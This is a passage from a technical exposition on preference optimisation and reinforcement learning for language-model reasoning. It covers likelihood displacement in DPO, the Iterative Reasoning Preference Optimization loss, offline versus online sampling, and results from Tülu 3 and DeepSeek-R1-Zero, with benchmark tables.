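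The difference comes from how models represent words. A model stores a vector for each word it can write, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. A DPO update on a pair of one-word responses favours words whose vectors align with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so the subtraction removes most of what makes "No" a refusal. The remaining vector can point towards an unrelated word or even one with the opposite meaning.

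The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues used DPO on pairs of Llama 3 8B Instruct's own responses to train it to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training lowered the model's refusal rate on those prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Adding an imitation term for the chosen response prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores worked better and raised the refusal rate well above where it started.

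DPO usually improves general instruction following, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often benign there. That would help explain why chat scores rise despite displacement. Their experiments did not cover mathematics, where a correct solution could lose probability to a correct paraphrase or to a wrong answer.

### Preferences with no exceptions

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, make a separate argument about certain preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share $p$ of judges prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$, their rewards differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the ideal trained model satisfies

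$$\frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer one chat answer to another. Training should then divide the relative odds of the less popular answer by 4 if $\beta = 1$, and by about a million if $\beta = 0.1$. The rejected answer keeps some probability in both cases, and $\beta$ controls how much. But every competent judge prefers 72 to 144 as the answer to the clips problem, so $p = 1$ and the last factor is zero for any $\beta$. The penalty for leaving the reference model then no longer limits how far the incorrect solution's probability can fall, and the loss can keep falling as long as that probability does.

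Chat data have this problem too, because a dataset with one verdict per pair looks unanimous even where people would disagree. However, similar pairs in chat data often have conflicting labels, which limits the gap a model can learn, whereas labels from checked answers rarely conflict.

Driving a wrong solution's probability to zero is harmful only because it affects other outputs. The DPO loss keeps falling as that probability falls, and it does little to protect the correct solution. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss is lowest when the rejected response has a probability near zero, whatever the probability of the chosen one.

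A separate reward model reduces the effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that reward models in practice never learn infinite reward differences, partly because developers regularise the models. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 also avoids the problem, because the rewards for correct and incorrect solutions differ by exactly 1. With a KL penalty and $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal model would multiply the odds of a correct solution relative to an incorrect one by a finite factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

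### Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization

The term that Pang and colleagues added to the DPO loss counteracts likelihood displacement. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect solution, their full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_c, y_r) - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{|y_c|}$$

The second part is an ordinary imitation loss on the chosen solution, averaged over its $|y_c|$ tokens. They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, with $\beta = 0.1$ on GSM8K.

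The added term gives the chosen solution's gradient more weight than the rejected one's, and its relative effect grows as the pair's gap widens. At the start of training, DPO gives each gradient a weight of 0.05. For a solution of 100 tokens, the new term adds 0.01 to the chosen side, which makes its weight 1.2 times the rejected side's. Once the gap reaches 15, DPO's weight has dropped to 0.018 and the ratio is 1.55. In the example with squared gradients of 4 and 9, a ratio of 1.25 is enough to stop the correct solution's probability from falling, so the term is slightly too weak at the start but strong enough by the time the gap reaches 15.

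The team trained the chat version of Llama 2 70B separately for each of three benchmarks. The comparison runs used either the pairs or the correct solutions from the first round.

| | GSM8K (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitation of the chosen solutions only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, then plain DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
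| DPO with the added term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

The gains shrank with each round, and on GSM8K the fourth round added only half a point. Pang and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of problems limited how much the model could learn. On ARC-Challenge, the supply of wrong answers also ran low, so the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third. Repetition still helped, as two rounds on GSM8K reached 78.0 per cent, compared with 74.8 for one round with twice as many pairs.

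The log-probability curves broadly fit the explanation. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less probable during training, especially when the model had first learned to imitate them. With the added term, they became more probable. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions widened in every run, so the gap alone could not have shown whether the chosen solutions were becoming more or less probable.

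On the other two benchmarks, plain DPO raised the chosen solutions' probability only slightly. MATH therefore fits this explanation less well, because DPO failed there without likelihood displacement in the strict sense. Failing to make correct solutions much more probable may be enough to prevent progress.

By contrast, imitation alone, which trained the model only on the chosen solutions, raised the probability of the rejected solutions on GSM8K almost as much as that of the chosen ones. The shared steps probably explain this too, since a model that learns to write a correct solution also learns most of the text in a similar wrong one.

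### How much of the gain came from the loss

The new loss may not explain the whole difference between the 26-point gain on GSM8K and the slight fall in self-rewarding training, because Pang and colleagues also replaced general chat prompts with GSM8K problems and the model's own grades with known answers. Only the comparison with plain DPO isolates the effect of the loss, and they ran it for just one round.

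In that round, the added term improved results on all three benchmarks, but its share of the gain varied a lot. On GSM8K, plain DPO gained 6.2 points and the added term a further 11.3. On ARC-Challenge, plain DPO gained 5.0 points and the added term 2.0. On MATH, plain DPO gained nothing and the added term 5.2 points.

This does not prove that the term helped by preventing displacement either, because the term also teaches the model to imitate correct solutions, which improves accuracy by itself. On MATH, imitation alone reached 16.8 per cent, within a point of the combined loss, so the rejected solutions added little there, but they added 8 points on GSM8K. Imitation followed by plain DPO did worse than imitation alone on both benchmarks, which suggests that the two terms have to act together.

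Plain DPO can also work well in mathematics. Tu and colleagues used it to get a 6-point gain with Qwen2.5-7B, so the loss does not always prevent improvement.

### Other repairs to the loss

Researchers have proposed many other losses. The table applies five of them to the earlier example, in which both solutions start at −20. In the bad outcome, the correct solution falls to −25 and the incorrect one to −40. In the good outcome, the correct solution rises to −15 and the incorrect one falls to −30. The calculation of the added term assumes that the solution has 100 tokens.

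| Loss | At the start | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| DPO with the added term | 0.893 | 0.451 | 0.351 |
| DPO-Positive, penalty weight 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.201 |
| Separate right-or-wrong loss | 1.386 | 1.101 | 0.787 |
| IPO | 25 | 100 | 100 |

The losses have different scales, so their absolute values are not comparable between rows. The important result is whether each loss differs between the last two columns.

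DPO-Positive behaves like DPO while the chosen response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. If the response becomes less probable than that, DPO-Positive adds a penalty that grows with the drop. In summarisation tests by Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, DPO-Positive and other losses with an explicit term for the chosen response made that response more probable.

Lin and Han use a separate right-or-wrong loss. Instead of comparing the two solutions, it classifies each by its own implicit reward:

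$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_c)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta\Delta(y_r)\big)$$

With plain DPO, the upward pull on the correct solution weakens as the gap widens, even if the correct solution is becoming less likely. Here the pull strengthens as that solution becomes less likely. In the bad outcome, it has risen from 0.5 to 0.62, while DPO's has dropped from 0.5 to 0.18.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO (identity preference optimisation) to handle cases where one solution is always preferred to the other. IPO penalises the squared difference between the gap and a fixed target, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$, so the incorrect solution's probability no longer has to approach zero. But the loss still depends only on the gap, so for a given gap it is the same whether the correct solution has become more or less likely. Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO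 as well.

Step-level DPO changes the pairs instead. It puts the correct early steps in the prompt and compares only what comes next, so training does not penalise those steps. The gains in Lin's comparison were small. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 54.2 per cent on MATH before training, 54.6 after DPO and 55.1 after step-level DPO. Lin's own method, which uses a different loss and combines whole solutions, reasoning steps and corrected calculations, reached 56.5.

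### Tests on newer models

Lin and Han compared losses on about 4,000 pairs of solutions. Qwen3-8B wrote the incorrect solutions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected them with as few edits as possible. DPO raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks only from 46.8 to 46.9 per cent, while the right-or-wrong loss reached 51.5 and a variant with a moving threshold reached 52.1. DPO gained 1.7 points on IFEval, so one loss on one set of mathematical pairs reproduced the familiar gap between instruction following and reasoning. However, DPO should do worst on near-identical solutions like these, and the correct ones came from a stronger model.

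Oh and colleagues used the more common set-up, in which the model writes both solutions. They sampled eight solutions to each MATH training problem and averaged the results over seven groups of benchmarks.

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.8 | 43.6 | 29.6 |
| DPO | 47.9 | 45.6 | 29.7 |
| DPO with the added term | 45.3 | 45.7 | 29.5 |
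| DPO-Positive | 44.9 | 47.2 | 25.0 |
| Future policy approximation | 51.8 | 49.4 | 30.9 |

Plain DPO improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 9 points and beat both repairs. The added term that seemed crucial for Llama 2 made no clear difference on the other two models, and DPO-Positive made Llama worse than it was before training. So making the chosen solution more likely does not guarantee better answers. Llama hardly improved with any loss, which fits the second explanation better than the third.

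The last row is Oh and colleagues' own method. It starts from a loss that rewards correct solutions and penalises incorrect ones without comparing them. Under that loss alone, correct solutions still became less probable, and accuracy dropped sharply after about 14,000 updates, so removing the comparison doesn't fully prevent displacement. Their method extrapolates the model's recent changes to predict which incorrect solutions are about to become improbable, then weakens the penalty on them. Most of the benefit came from weakening the penalty early. The results suggest that penalising incorrect solutions too strongly remains a problem, even if earlier fixes don't reliably solve it.

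Other 2026 work is more general. For near-identical pairs, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries small random changes to the model and favours those that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It reports better chat win rates. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to DPO's KL penalty that resist displacement and remain practical to compute. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a theoretical example in which DPO lowers the probability of the responses in the dataset because it wrongly infers high rewards for responses outside it. Adding an imitation term does not solve the problem in this example, which suggests that a simple fix may not be enough.

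Lanchantin and colleagues, however, found no benefit from the added term when they refreshed the training samples often. This suggests that the damage from displacement depends on how long a model trains on the same pairs. If probability moves to a new wrong answer, fresh samples will soon contain that answer, and the checking program will mark it as wrong. With a fixed set of pairs, the wrong answer can become more likely without ever appearing in the training data.

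## Fourth explanation: training on old samples

The fourth explanation is that preference training helped reasoning so little because it relied on old samples, while reinforcement learning generates new ones throughout. Preference pairs sampled before training contain the mistakes the model made then. As the model learns, it makes different mistakes, which the old pairs don't correct.

### How samples go stale

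In the clips problem, a model that has learned to avoid 24 and 144 may start answering 96, by treating May's sales as equal to April's. None of the stored pairs contains this answer, so offline DPO cannot directly discourage it, whereas online training would soon sample and penalise it.

The set of problems that yield preference pairs also changes as the model improves. If a model solves a hard problem only 5 per cent of the time, eight attempts will usually all fail and produce no pair. At a success rate of 20 per cent, all eight fail only 17 per cent of the time. Offline training keeps the original pairs, so it misses problems that produced no pair at first but that the model later solves more often.

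Small changes also add up quickly over a long solution. If each token in a 100-token solution becomes 2 per cent more probable, the whole solution becomes about seven times as probable. The stored samples can therefore stop being typical of the model after fairly little training. This matters because reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward of the responses the model gives now, and the direction that does so is

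$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Both averages are over the current model's responses. With responses from an older model, the right-hand side generally points in a different direction, unless each response is weighted by its current probability divided by its old one. These weights soon become extreme over whole responses, so PPO applies them token by token and clips them. DPO has no such correction. Its loss can be computed on pairs from any source, which makes offline training possible, but the pairs may contain responses that the model no longer gives.

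### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

The first evidence came from comparing offline DPO with PPO, which samples new responses during training. In early 2024, DPO often led academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT and Claude relied on reward models and reinforcement learning. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that well-tuned PPO beat the alternatives in every case tested and set records at the time on difficult programming competitions.

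Ivison and colleagues ran a broader comparison on five of their preference datasets. They trained Tülu 2 13B on each with DPO, then trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it for PPO. The table gives PPO's lead over DPO in points.

| Preference dataset | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | −1.1 |
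| HH-RLHF | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Average | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +0.1 |

PPO's advantage over DPO was not specific to reasoning. PPO was better at coding with all five datasets, but its average lead of 1.3 points in reasoning came mostly from Nectar, where DPO had made the starting model worse. Without Nectar, that lead falls to 0.3 points. PPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 3.4 points, although the wider instruction-following category barely changed.

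It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from new samples. PPO also differs from DPO in its loss, its separate reward model and its value model, any of which could have contributed. To isolate the effect of sample age, an experiment has to change only how often the model generates new responses.

### From offline to online training

Lanchantin and colleagues did this with DPO and ran GRPO for comparison. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained it on competition problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, using 64 problems per update. A program checked the answers. For testing, they sampled 50 answers to each problem and averaged the results.

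| Training on checked mathematics | MATH500 (%) | NuminaMath test set (%) | AMC23 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| Semi-online DPO, new samples every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, new samples every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO gained 6.3 points on MATH500, and online DPO gained 11.3. Every method that used new samples also beat offline DPO by at least 2.4 points on the NuminaMath test set, which gives the least noisy comparison because it has 1,980 problems. The differences among the methods that used new samples are small enough to be noise, especially on AMC23, a competition set with only 40 problems.

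Refreshing the samples every 100 updates, or every 6,400 problems at 64 problems per update, worked as well as refreshing them after every update. The samples therefore need to be fairly recent, but they do not have to come from the latest version of the model. This allows separate machines to generate a large batch of responses in parallel while training continues.

In the mathematics comparison, the semi-online and online DPO runs also updated the reference model, while the offline run kept the original one, so the new samples may not account for the whole difference.

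The chat experiment avoids this problem because the reference model stayed fixed in every run. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the same Llama model on 1,000 real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. A public reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses, and DPO used the best and worst responses to each prompt as a pair. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the trained models on the usual chat benchmarks, with length-controlled scores for AlpacaEval 2.

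| Training on chat | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 as judge | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, new samples every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, new samples every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
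| Online DPO | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training on new samples again helped a lot, with online DPO beating offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, depending on the benchmark and judge. GRPO scored lower than online DPO on three of the four measures and higher on the fourth, so neither was consistently better. Refreshing the samples every 100 updates was unstable here, perhaps because there were only 1,000 prompts and the model would have gone through them all about three times between refreshes.

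### Old samples hold back chat too

Offline training did not do relatively well in chat, as it should have if old samples were the main reason that reasoning improved less than chat. Offline DPO achieved 56 per cent of online DPO's gain on MATH500 and 44 per cent on the NuminaMath test set. In chat, it achieved 44 to 46 per cent on three measures and 24 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as judge. The comparison is rough because the scales and training settings differ, but it gives no sign that old samples did more harm in mathematics.

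The earlier iterative experiments suggest the same. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model trained on only about 4,000 to 7,000 new pairs in each round. The semi-online run that refreshed every 100 updates used a similar number, since roughly half of its 6,400 problems produced no pair, so by this measure the two runs' samples were about equally fresh. Yet the self-rewarding model's GSM8K score fell. Pang and colleagues used roughly ten times as many pairs per round but labelled them by correctness, and their model improved greatly.

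In *RLHF Workflow*, where a general reward model ranked the answers, iterative DPO likewise had a much larger advantage over offline DPO in chat than in mathematics. New samples seem to help the model learn more from whatever feedback it receives. If that feedback mostly reflects chat quality, chat will gain most. Training on old samples can therefore limit improvement in mathematics, but it doesn't by itself explain why chat improved more.

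### Why online DPO and GRPO perform alike

The similar scores of online DPO and GRPO are less surprising once their updates are written side by side. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) does this for rewards of 1 and 0, leaving out GRPO's clipping. Suppose $m$ of $G$ responses are correct and $n$ are wrong. Each correct response then has a scaled advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$, and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Writing $s_i$ for the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, the GRPO step is

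$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \hat{A}_i\, s_i = \frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where the bars mark averages over the correct and the wrong responses. The bracket is the same as the average of $s_c - s_r$ over all $mn$ possible pairs of a correct and a wrong response. DPO's step for one such pair is likewise a positive weight times $s_c - s_r$. Both methods therefore push correct responses up relative to wrong ones, and differ only in the weight they give each comparison.

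In the clips problem, with three correct attempts out of eight, GRPO's weight is $\sqrt{15}/8 = 0.484$, and it stays there as long as three in eight succeed. DPO's weight shrinks as the gap within a pair widens, so DPO eases off once it has separated that pair, whereas GRPO eases off when the model gets nearly all its attempts right. The algebra assumes that both methods use the same responses, so it is not evidence for offline DPO.

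Wu, Ma and colleagues argue in *It Takes Two* (2025) that GRPO works because of this contrast between right and wrong answers. If the contrast matters more than an accurate estimate of the average reward, two responses may be enough, one correct with an advantage of +1 and one wrong with −1, although GRPO is usually thought to need large groups to make that estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of 2 did as well as groups of 16 in that study, but recommends pairs mainly for problems that the model solves 30 to 70 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 5 per cent, a pair would contain one right and one wrong answer less than a tenth of the time.

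Lanchantin and colleagues saw some benefit from larger groups, up to a point. GRPO reached 55.7 per cent on MATH500 with 4 responses per problem, 58.1 with 8 and 57.6 with 12. Adding the DPO and GRPO losses together made no substantial difference, as one would expect if the two provide much the same signal.

The different weights may still matter. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) extends the result to GRPO with clipping and criticises GRPO for giving all correct responses in a group the same weight, even if some are already much more probable than the wrong ones. The paper's own method, ConSPO, gives more weight to pairs that the model separates poorly, much as DPO does. On a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ConSPO raised the average over seven mathematics benchmarks from 33.5 to 44.4, compared with 40.0 for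 GRPO and 42.8 for the best of the other variants.

GRPO may also tolerate older samples better than its usual description suggests. Lanchantin and colleagues ran it only online because they found no adequate justification for reusing old responses with its whole-response advantages. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al.) gives a justification for a basic form of GRPO, and recommends limiting the size of updates and deliberately choosing or weighting the training samples.

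### Where the benefit of new samples comes from

New samples have an obvious benefit when a program can identify the new mistakes in them. The benefit is harder to explain with a learned reward model, because if that model was trained on the same preference pairs that DPO would use, its scores for new responses can't add information about what people prefer.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved this formally in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They assume that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of reward functions, and that training finds the exact optimum in each case. Under these assumptions, training a reward model and doing reinforcement learning against it gives the same final model as DPO on the original pairs, so in theory online training should have no advantage.

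Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training on a summarisation task, using models from Pythia, an older open family. They trained both versions with DPO, using the same settings and number of updates, to rule out differences between PPO and DPO. The offline version used human preference pairs. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and a reward model trained on those same pairs picked the best and worst. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version won clearly, and its lead stayed at about 10 to 12 points when they reduced the amount of preference data.

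They then tested several possible reasons for online training's advantage. The optimiser was the same here, which counts against Xu and colleagues' suggestion that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result, although it should have helped if extra samples simply made the optimum easier to find. Online training also kept its advantage when all the preference data came from a single model, so the reward model did not need unusually varied data.

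Another explanation concerns coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible responses the preference data include. Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that offline methods such as DPO need broader coverage than online ones, because they can't control how far the model moves from its reference on responses outside the stored pairs. The new wrong answer of 96 in the clips problem is one such response. Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it fully explains it, partly because adding an explicit penalty for leaving the reference model does not fully close the gap.

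Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. A reward model only has to score the finished text. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the probabilities of individual tokens, so learning it amounts to learning how to write the text. In their tests, separate reward models did predict held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit rewards. Once a simple reward model has been learned, reinforcement learning only has to search among models that would score well under it.

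If this explanation is right, the online advantage should vanish where writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the other, the reward was word overlap with a reference summary. To judge well, a reward model would have to have learned the reference summaries, and a model that had learned them could write them out. Online training brought no improvement in that test.

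Neither test involved reasoning, but Swamy and colleagues expect the online advantage to grow on problems that need longer planning. Mathematics with an answer key seems a likely place to see this, since matching a number is trivial and solving the problem may be very hard. The Llama results don't clearly support this, because new samples helped chat at least as much as mathematics. That may be because the program that checked the mathematics answers was not learned from preference pairs, so the argument about learning a simple judge does not directly apply.

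### Six rounds of DPO against reinforcement learning

If samples need only be fairly recent, repeated rounds of DPO should compete with reinforcement learning in mathematics. Tu and colleagues tested this on the pretrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They took 8,000 of the harder MATH problems, sampled new solutions in each of six rounds, and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. They compared the resulting model with models other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning with checked answers.

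| | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.8 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 32.0 |
| Six rounds of DPO | 74.8 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 67.5 | 26.7 | 48.2 |
| GRPO | 76.2 | 32.7 | 38.1 | 55.0 | 16.7 | 43.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 78.0 | 33.1 | 36.6 | 60.0 | 26.7 | 46.9 |
| PURE-VR | 79.8 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 47.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 80.4 | 39.7 | 38.8 | 57.5 | 26.7 | 48.7 |

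DPO averages 48.2, near the top of the reinforcement learning models' range of 43.7 to 48.7. However, it ranks that high largely because of AMC23, where it leads the next best models by 7.5 points, or three problems out of 40. On the three larger benchmarks alone, DPO averages 49.0, level with GRPO (49.0) and SimpleRL-Zero (49.2) but about four points behind PURE-VR and SimpleRL-Zoo. It has the lowest MATH500 score of the trained models.

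DPO used much less compute. Each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and an hour of training on four A800 graphics processors, so all six rounds took less than a day, or under 4 processor-days. Tu and colleagues estimate that a single processor would need two or three days. PURE-VR took a day on eight A100s (8 processor-days), and SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 of the faster H100s (48 processor-days).

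The reward model can go out of date along with the samples, because one trained on an early model's solutions may not detect a later model's mistakes. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, Tu and colleagues retrained the reward model after each round on the latest solutions, which DeepSeek-V3 had annotated. Qwen's average score over four benchmarks rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third. The reward model also got better at finding mistakes.

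### When the new samples are all alike

New samples help less if they all resemble one another. Lanchantin and colleagues tracked this through the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where the sum covers every token $v$ that could come next. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 99 per cent, the entropy is only 0.06. Low entropy is not bad in itself, since a model that knows the answer should be confident. But when eight attempts at a problem are nearly identical, they tend to be all right or all wrong, and neither DPO nor GRPO learns anything from them.

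During training on mathematics, entropy fell substantially with semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO. With offline DPO, entropy was measured on samples from the original model, so the apparent lack of a fall does not show whether the trained model's entropy changed. Entropy fell less in chat training, perhaps because the reward model's scores are more graded than right or wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues tried rewarding higher entropy, at several strengths, but could not reliably keep it stable.

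Response length could also collapse. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct, so the pairs tended to favour brevity. With a fixed reference model, online DPO sometimes made solutions extremely short, and accuracy fell. Updating the reference model helped to prevent this. The term that Pang and colleagues added brought no benefit in these runs and did not stop the fall in entropy. The chosen solutions were not losing much probability, so the term had little to correct.

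Tu and colleagues countered the loss of variety by sampling more randomly. Their model had almost stopped improving after three rounds at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so they raised it to 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the last. The more varied solutions brought further gains. They still doubt that this approach can match reinforcement learning in large-scale or very long training, because they think DPO explores too little to keep improving.

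## What reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has achieved

In Tu and colleagues' comparison, six rounds of DPO on checked answers nearly matched reinforcement learning from the same base model, but all of those runs were fairly small. Larger runs have brought much bigger gains. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024. In contrast, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) added only a few points in mathematics to Tülu 3, the first model whose training was called RLVR. Both used programs to check answers, so the reward alone can't explain the difference.

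### Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 models in three stages: SFT, DPO on pairs that GPT-4o had rated, and RLVR with PPO. The RLVR stage used three sets of prompts, each with its own way of checking responses.

- For 7,473 GSM8K training problems, the program took the last number in the response and compared it with the known answer.
- For 7,500 MATH training problems, it looked for the answer in several formats, because models often ignored the one requested.
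- For 14,973 instructions, it checked a constraint of the kind IFEval uses, such as an exact number of paragraphs.

A correct response received a reward of 10, and a response that did not finish within the token limit received a penalty of 10.

| Model | Stage | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | IFEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | SFT | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 |
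| | DPO | 84.3 | 42.0 | 81.1 | 33.5 |
| | RLVR | 87.6 | 43.7 | 82.4 | 34.5 |
| 70B | SFT | 91.1 | 53.7 | 82.1 | 26.3 |
| | DPO | 93.5 | 62.3 | 82.6 | 49.6 |
| | RLVR | 93.5 | 63.0 | 83.2 | 49.8 |
| 405B | SFT | 93.6 | 63.4 | 82.4 | 30.4 |
| | DPO | 94.2 | 59.9 | 85.0 | 49.8 |
| | RLVR | 95.5 | 67.3 | 86.0 | 51.4 |

For the 8B model, preference training with DPO improved mathematics more than RLVR did. DPO raised the GSM8K score by 8.1 points and the MATH score by 10.5, and RLVR then added 3.3 and 1.7. The 70B model gained nothing on GSM8K from RLVR, probably because its score was already close to the maximum. The model also barely moved from its starting point during RLVR, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a low learning rate. For the 405B model, however, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR raised it by 7.4.

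DPO had an advantage in this comparison because it came first, when there was more left to gain. Its preference pairs also included responses from other models and about 35,000 mathematics prompts. RLVR had advantages too, since two of its prompt sets came from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, and the team chose the final 8B model by its scores on MATH and IFEval. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 per cent on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, but those models tended to do worse on other tests.

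Lambert and colleagues also applied RLVR directly to an SFT model, skipping DPO. RLVR reached the same training reward on GSM8K as it did from a DPO model, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger DPO model usually gave better test scores.

### Adding a reward model's scores to the check

In a further experiment on GSM8K, the team added a general reward model's scores to the reward from the checking program. GSM8K results were better with the program's reward alone, and adding the scores made the average over all benchmarks noisier. A likely reason is that the program gives all correct solutions the same reward, while the added scores also push the model towards the correct solutions that the reward model rates higher, possibly for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

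The reward model was still useful for initialising PPO's value model, where it led to better GSM8K and average scores than the DPO model did.

Even with correct labels, training still had to keep the model close to its starting point. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the model moved further away and its average score usually fell. On GSM8K and MATH, a weaker penalty did not reliably increase even the reward the model was trained on.

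### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped both the supervised and the preference stage and applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. They suspected that human-written solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because such solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

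The prompt required only a reasoning process followed by an answer, each inside its own tags. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for using the tags, and neither part scored how the model reasoned. A program checked results by matching mathematical answers or running code against test cases.

Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and a majority vote over 16 attempts reached 86.7 per cent. The 62-point rise equals about 19 of the competition's 30 problems, which is too large a gain to be explained by chance.

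The responses also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. After 8,200 updates, the developers gave it more room for this by doubling the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

R1-Zero had no supervised fine-tuning, but it had seen plenty of worked reasoning in its pretraining data, which contained a lot of mathematics and code and many web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add those answers deliberately. Guo and colleagues think this material enabled the model to produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning gave the model new abilities or made better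 use of existing ones.
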